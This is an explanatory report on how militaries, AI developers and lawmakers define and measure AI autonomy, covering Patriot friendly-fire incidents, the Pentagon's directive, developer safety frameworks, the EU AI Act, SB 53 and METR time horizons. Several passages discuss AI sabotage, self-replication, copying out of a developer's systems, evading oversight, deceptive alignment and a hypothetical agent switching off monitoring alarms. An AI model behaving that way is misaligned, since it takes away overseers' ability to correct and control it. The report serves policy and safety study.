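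In the first case, the battery's software classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery. The plane did not answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, and the crew fired. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

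This crew was in the loop, since the missile would not have launched unless a person had decided to fire it. People had a smaller role in the second case. Paul Scharre, who worked on the 2012 directive at the Pentagon, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic mode. When it detected what seemed to be an incoming missile, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The battery then fired by itself at a missile that did not exist, and its interceptors hit the F/A-18.

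Any crew would have had difficulty telling a false alarm from a real one. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the main campaign. If every flight had passed within a Patriot's view, and the software had mistaken one in 4,500 for a missile, about half of the missile warnings would have been false. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

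A few seconds to override should therefore count as supervision only if the operator could discover a mistake in that time. Suppose an operator has eight seconds to cancel a launch but sees only the software's label, "missile", and so has no reason to cancel. The unsupervised time is longer than eight seconds, because it lasts until someone with other information, such as an air traffic controller, could intervene. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a full minute, and their main problem was that they lacked a second source of information.

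The directive came nine years after these accidents, and it addresses some of their causes. It requires realistic testing, operator training and displays that trained operators can readily understand. But it classes a weapon as operator-supervised if its design gives the operator a chance to intervene, so a battery could qualify even if its crew were unable to intervene on a particular day. The directive also exempts automatic defence of a base from senior review if the weapon selects materiel targets, which normally include aircraft with people inside.

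### The 2026 revision

The meaning of "fully autonomous weapons" became part of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon early in 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and use in fully autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). In February Anthropic defined these as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. That seems narrower than the directive's autonomous class, which includes weapons with an operator on the loop. Anthropic accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but objected that today's leading AI systems are too unreliable to power them. US policy doesn't ban these weapons, so "any lawful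 use" could include them. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

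On June 5, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. This comes close to limiting unsupervised time, but the memorandum sets no deadline for corrective action, so it might come after an attack.

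Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the pace in a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego 2026). He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such an incident, hoping that a host country would then restrict US bases or flights. Gallego asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and requested answers by June 26. NOTUS reported the following week that he had not heard back.

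Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update and had earlier divided weapon autonomy into three dimensions with Scharre, was less worried. He trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons but wanted Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force. Gallego's concern is still reasonable, because the Pentagon could keep every definition in the directive but weaken the testing and review attached to them. A weapon would then stay in the same class with less protection against its failures.

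A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on June 10 would write the review process into law and make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

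The 90 days ran out on September 3. No revised directive had become public by early December, so the 2023 text remained the latest public version. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress could learn of a revision before the public does. Work on the weapons has continued. A Pentagon memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

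## What do AI developers' safety frameworks and AI laws measure?

AI companies set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with a threshold for autonomy, and they worried most about a model that could keep itself running and make copies of itself without human help. All three have since given more weight to how much AI research a model can take over or speed up. Research output differs from discretion, scope and unsupervised time, since a model can contribute a great deal of research under close supervision. Lawmakers in the European Union and California refer to autonomy and human oversight, but they set no level at which a system becomes too autonomous.

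### Anthropic's early thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. One trigger for stricter safeguards was autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire money and computing power, run copies of itself and adapt when people try to stop it. Anthropic planned to test for early signs of this ability with a list of practical tasks, and set the threshold at success on half of them.

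A model with this ability could widen its own scope by renting more servers, and could run for a long time before anyone found and switched off all its copies. The threshold therefore covered scope and unsupervised time, but only what a model could obtain for itself. An agent would not have met the threshold just because its operators had knowingly given it a thousand servers.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, reduced replication to a "checkpoint". According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaching the checkpoint would prompt more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically trigger the safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that replication at the levels it first considered did not justify the stricter standard.

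The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The figure predated version 2. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic described it as a benchmark from the original text and admitted replacing the placeholder test tasks without first updating the policy. As in METR's estimates, the hours are a person's working time, so an agent might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes with an engineer watching throughout.

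Version 2 also added a threshold for AI research. Anthropic reasoned that models able to advance AI development could bring rapid, unpredictable progress that outpaced the company's ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

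The entry-level test became hard to apply within a year. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations, scoring too high for the tests to distinguish them. Anthropic also surveyed its own staff about whether the model, with modest improvements to its scaffold or tools, could soon do an entry-level researcher's job. One respondent never directly said that the chance of this within three months was below 50%.

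METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, partly because AI could greatly accelerate research before it fully automated anyone's job. A test based on replaced labour can miss this acceleration, which is a serious flaw. If an agent does 90% of every researcher's work but still needs each of them for the other 10%, the test counts no one as replaced.

### Reliance, access and ability in one threshold

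A complete rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026, and the company has revised it four times since. On December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. Two of that version's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", and one concerns automated research.

The threshold for misaligned systems covers AI that is "highly relied on", with "extensive access to sensitive assets" and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A system meets the threshold if this combination makes it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raised the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had almost the same definition under the heading "High-stakes sabotage opportunities".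 Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems inside AI companies, where they could tamper with their successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

This definition mixes usage, scope and capability. How much people rely on a system is usage. Its access to sensitive assets is scope, which depends on what the company permits. Its capacity for goal-directed operation and subterfuge is a capability, and includes some ability to exercise discretion. The mixture is deliberate, since Anthropic titles the column "Capability or usage threshold".

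Suppose a company runs the same model in two departments. On the help desk, it reads order records and drafts replies. In the research division, it edits training code, and staff rarely check its changes. Only the research system comes near the threshold, and the company could move it further away by removing its access to the code. That change would not have affected whether the model met the 2023 and 2024 thresholds, because they depended on what the model was capable of, regardless of where it ran.

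The definition is imprecise because Anthropic gives no numbers for "extensive" or "moderate", so two careful assessors could disagree about the same system. It also leaves out unsupervised time. Two agents could match on reliance, access and ability even if a person reviews one agent's changes within the hour and nobody reviews the other's for a month. Supervision is considered only at the next stage, when a developer has to argue that its systems will not carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects such arguments to draw on code review, monitoring, limits on access and evidence that models are not inclined to deceive. Anthropic itself commits to describing these matters in its periodic risk reports.

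One requirement comes close to measuring granted autonomy. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", whether or not the model has reached a threshold.

### Replaced labour and the pace of progress

The automated-research threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The earlier rate is either the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest pace it has observed over at least three model generations without such help, whichever is faster.

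Anthropic has acknowledged that its threshold, meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize". In version 3.0 of its safety framework, the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. In July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

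The difference between progress and productivity is large. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two years' gains, which is 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still triples, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one year.

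Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that this would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter about equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work. She thinks the multiple needed today is nearer ten, with wide uncertainty, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. On this model, even if AI tripled every researcher's output, the company would still be well short of the threshold.

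Neither route to the threshold measures how autonomous a system is. A laboratory whose researchers approve every change their agents make could meet the threshold if its progress doubled. Another laboratory might let agents run experiments unsupervised for a week at a time, but if a chip shortage held its progress steady, it would not meet the threshold unless those agents could also replace the whole research staff.

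The pace of AI development still matters because faster development leaves people less time to find a problem in one model before the company uses it to help build the next. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and if the pace doubled, a six-month gap would contain what had been a year's worth of change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of people losing control. Anthropic still classifies the subject under autonomy, and its February 2026 risk report covers automated research in a chapter titled "Autonomy threat model 2".

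### The November 2026 finding

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its prospectus for investors that it had met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

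Eight days earlier, the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, the day before the finding, the company published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests), in which it concluded that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That conclusion is compatible with the finding, which concerned where the company's research was heading rather than a single model.

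Some outsiders thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had studied the company's internal data and concluded that its models' capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, took the results to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed it, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned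 against so early a date.

A company's finding about expected progress is hard for anyone else to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help rival developers. The redactions included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence such a finding depends on. Zinner nonetheless defends using expectations, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. A company that waited for them would make its safety decisions late.

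The November finding does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. At this threshold, the company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' propensities, and try harder to break its own safeguards. It also promises risk reports with outside review. The detailed rule requires that review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. It is unclear which model, if any, counts as highly capable under the finding, because the finding is based on the company's trajectory. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

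### Softer consequences and the replies to them

Reaching a threshold had firmer consequences under earlier versions of the policy. Anthropic had promised to stop training beyond a certain point unless it could be sure of safety, but dropped that promise in the February rewrite, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to reporting capabilities and monitoring practices for the high-stakes sabotage threshold, and to pursuing the goals on a public roadmap for the automated research threshold.

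Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The company still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal account, predicts that some people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. His *Anthropic Risk Report* predicts that if a model crosses any threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find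 another way to ignore the crossing, though he would rather developers honoured the threshold anyway.

Anthropic's history gives this prediction some support. In 2024 it demoted the replication threshold because it no longer thought the ability dangerous enough at that level. That judgment may have been correct, but a revision made merely for convenience would look the same. The November finding is evidence against the prediction. Anthropic had narrowed the automated-research threshold in July and still declared it met four months later, although by then meeting it placed a much smaller burden on the company.

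### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a beta version of its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. It graded models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. To score high on autonomy, a model had to carry out new, open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step toward improving itself. It would score critical if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction, copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite their security, or conduct AI research with no human help.

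Research ability, escape and self-support thus shared one grade, although a model can be capable of one without the others. A model might be very good at improving training code but unable to rent a server. Someone who knew only that a model was "critical" could not tell whether to tighten security or slow down the research.

The second version, from April 2025, split up the category. AI self-improvement became one of three tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. Tracked categories have thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy became a research category, as did autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI monitors and studies the research categories but sets no thresholds for them.

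OpenAI said it did not track long-range autonomy because the risk did not yet pass all five of its tests. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what people could do before, and either too sudden or too lasting to remedy afterwards. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient to cause a severe harm such as a major cyberattack, without a person directing them. This is the part of the framework closest to discretion and unsupervised time.

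The choice is defensible when the danger of a long independent run is a cyberattack, because the cybersecurity category should catch a model able to mount one. But it leaves out harms that need little technical skill. An agent with legitimate access to a company's monitoring system could switch off the alarms without attacking anything, and whether that mattered would depend on how long it took someone to notice.

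A model reaches OpenAI's high threshold for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a jump between model generations, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speed a lagging one. OpenAI's speed test requires five times the baseline pace, and Anthropic's requires two times. However, the companies use different baselines, and OpenAI's safeguards begin at the high threshold, which is below critical.

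### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind made a similar change in stages. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. In the first version, from May 2024, a model reached the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Anthropic had originally described its concern in almost the same terms, and DeepMind's level also measured the scope a model could gain for itself.

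The February 2025 version dropped the separate autonomy level but kept the levels for machine-learning research. It also added "instrumental reasoning" as a test for deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately works against its developers' intentions while appearing to cooperate. The September 2025 version kept the research levels and the test, and required a safety review before large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the advanced research levels, even if those models are never sold.

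That version separates two research thresholds that Anthropic puts under one heading. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. Evaluators can in principle test whether a model is capable of automating this work before anyone uses it that way, but the acceleration level, as worded, applies only after progress has sped up. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording avoids this delay but depends on forecasts that outsiders may never see.

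Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels relate more closely to loss of control than any research threshold does. A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company suggests responding with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, but this may not be enough at the second level.

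This measures whether supervision works. Even if an engineer reads an agent's log every ten minutes, an agent that can keep its actions out of the log can go unsupervised for much longer. But the level depends only on ability, so a model could reach it without ever having tried to hide anything and without access to anything worth sabotaging.

### The European wording

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention, which could mean discretion or unsupervised time. The definition requires only a little autonomy, so it covers both a spam filter and an agent that runs a company's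 accounts.

The Act's stricter rules depend mostly on what people use a system for. Software that screens job applicants is generally high-risk because of the decision it informs, even if a recruiter reads every result. The main measure is therefore scope, meaning which people and which parts of their lives a system affects. The Act assesses scope from the provider's intended purpose, much as the car industry assigns an automation level from the design.

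Autonomy also appears in Article 14, which requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be proportionate to its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The people responsible must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't specify how long a system with a given level of autonomy may run unsupervised or which actions it may take.

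The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a threshold that doesn't measure discretion, scope or unsupervised time. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk, and the factors it considers include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

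The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, and defines it as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changed goals, and a model creating or improving AI systems on its own.

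The code comes closer than any company framework to separating the different quantities. Developers who follow it must consider a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its "affordances", which include the tools it can use and the level of human oversight. But each developer sets its own thresholds, so signatories can comply with thresholds as different as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

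### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it does not grade autonomy. It defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome, as a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

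The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or engaging, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

This wording depends more directly than the other texts on unsupervised time, or at least on whether supervision was real. If an agent steals from thousands of bank accounts while an employee clicks "approve" on a request every few seconds, the employee is formally in the loop. Whether the theft counts depends on the word "meaningful", which the law doesn't define. The question can be hard to answer, as when the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in 2003, because a person made that decision but lacked the information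 to get it right.

SB 53 also requires large developers to address risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. Even if no one is injured, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such reports record what models did in practice, which a capability threshold cannot show.

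### The measures side by side

In the table, "none directly" means that a text measures something other than discretion, scope or unsupervised time. Most of the developers' entries are capabilities. Entries that involve permission or practice come mainly from recent texts and legal texts.

| Text | What it measures | Nearest of the three quantities | Capability, permission or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
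| Anthropic, 2023 | Survival and replication without people | Scope and unsupervised time that a model could gain for itself | Capability |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Expert tasks of two to eight hours; entry-level research work | None directly | Capability |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, misaligned systems | Reliance, access to sensitive assets, goal-directed operation and subterfuge | Scope, with some discretion | All three |
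| Anthropic, version 3.4, automated research | Replaced labour; pace of progress | None directly | Capability for labour; practice or forecast for pace |
| OpenAI, 2023, model autonomy | Research ability, escape and replication | Scope and unsupervised time, in part | Capability |
| OpenAI, 2025, self-improvement | Help to researchers; pace of progress | None directly | Capability; practice for pace |
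| OpenAI, 2025, long-range autonomy | Long series of actions without direction (no threshold) | Discretion and unsupervised time | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, 2024, autonomy | Acquiring resources and running copies | Scope | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, machine-learning research | Replaced labour; pace of progress | None directly | Capability for labour; practice for pace |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, instrumental reasoning | Situational awareness and stealth | Unsupervised time, through evaded oversight | Capability |
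| EU AI Act, definition | Some independence from people | Discretion or unsupervised time | Capability, by design |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Area of use | Scope | Permission, through intended purpose |
| EU code of practice, loss of control | Whether people can direct, modify or shut down a model | All three, as contributing factors | All three, plus propensity |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Severe harm without meaningful oversight, or through evaded control | Unsupervised time | Practice, as a foreseeable incident |

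## What do tests and usage studies of AI agents measure?

Developers need evidence to judge whether a model has reached one of their thresholds. Evaluators give agents tasks and record which ones they complete. AI companies study the logs of agents in use, and other researchers read an agent's code or test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The best-known result of this work, METR's time horizon, measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long it can work unsupervised, even though it is expressed in hours. Usage records come closer to measuring unsupervised time, and code inspection comes closer to measuring scope, but both leave out a lot.

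### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used the time a person needs to do a task as a single, easily understood scale for comparing very different models. Their 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data files to a new format, with the rules worked out from examples, takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

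METR first timed skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human results.

Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results:

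*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)))

Here *P* is the probability that the agent completes a task, *t* is the time a person needs for it, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the logarithms are base 2, each doubling of task time matters equally, so going from one hour to two matters as much as going from eight to sixteen.

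Suppose an agent has *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. A sixteen-hour task is two doublings longer, so *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. On a four-hour task, the two logarithms cancel and *P* is exactly 50%.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. For *P* to be 80%, the exponential term must equal 0.25, so the task must be ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

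Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability. If *b* were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about an hour and 48 minutes. The original curve's 99% horizon is only about 70 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

An agent may consistently complete some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. METR, which then put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, looked at the agent's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

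### Task difficulty and running time

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR publishes its estimates, corrects the most common misreading of the time horizon, that it is how long current agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a working program in one go and need to look up less. METR doesn't report their running times, which vary with the company hosting the model and the agent's set-up.

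Running time can also be far longer than the horizon. An agent that checks every minute whether a website is still up could run for a year, but each check is a task of a minute or less. METR similarly regards a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is one that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem.

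The horizon doesn't measure scope either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. The agent could have done the same damage in a ten-second run. A model's horizon would be the same whether its operators kept it in a sealed container or gave it access to every customer's account.

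The time horizon captures a little discretion, since a longer task usually involves more choices about means. But METR's tasks come with clear goals and criteria for success, so people have already chosen the ends. METR's newest tests go somewhat further. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore have a horizon of many hours and still make poor choices when nobody has told it what a good result looks like. That would be a reason to limit its discretion, but people couldn't identify the problem from the horizon alone.

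The time horizon is still useful as a measure of capability. A model that usually fails at hour-long tasks is unlikely to carry out a month-long plan without help. This was the reasoning behind thresholds stated in hours, such as Anthropic's old two-to-eight-hour checkpoint.

### METR's newest figures and their margins

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and revised its estimates. The table also includes a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

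| Model | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

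The ranges widen because METR had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she concludes that progress was much faster than she had predicted in January. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

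METR published an update with longer tasks on November 20 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A horizon grows about tenfold in a year at the newer rate and a little over threefold at the older one.

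The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for errors in the times recorded for people doing the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported ten-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about four to 23 hours. METR also ignores failed human attempts when calculating task times, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

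METR's estimate of a task's length depends on whom it times. On a small set of real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that took a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half. The agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

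The same proportional increase in human time can mean different increases in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some kinds of task, human time is also a poor guide to how hard AI will find the work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 analysis of METR's results, points out that AI struggles with some simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, but needs very little time for some work that takes people extremely long.

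These problems would make a threshold in hours hard to apply to models close to it. If a framework required new safeguards at a ten-hour horizon, Opus 4.6 would have crossed that threshold on METR's central estimate, but the range of uncertainty was wide enough to dispute this. The framework would also have to specify a success rate and whose hours to count.

### How people use Claude Code

Anthropic's usage study from February 2026 measured what agents did for real users. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and time each turn, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. On the public interface that other companies use to build their own agents, it could study only separate actions, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading them directly.

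Most turns are short, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It has fallen somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

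One turn in a thousand isn't especially rare for a frequent user. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who started 250 turns a week would reach a turn of that length about once a month.

Anthropic's own staff also intervened less often, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have supervised the agent less closely, or they may have watched just as closely and found less to correct.

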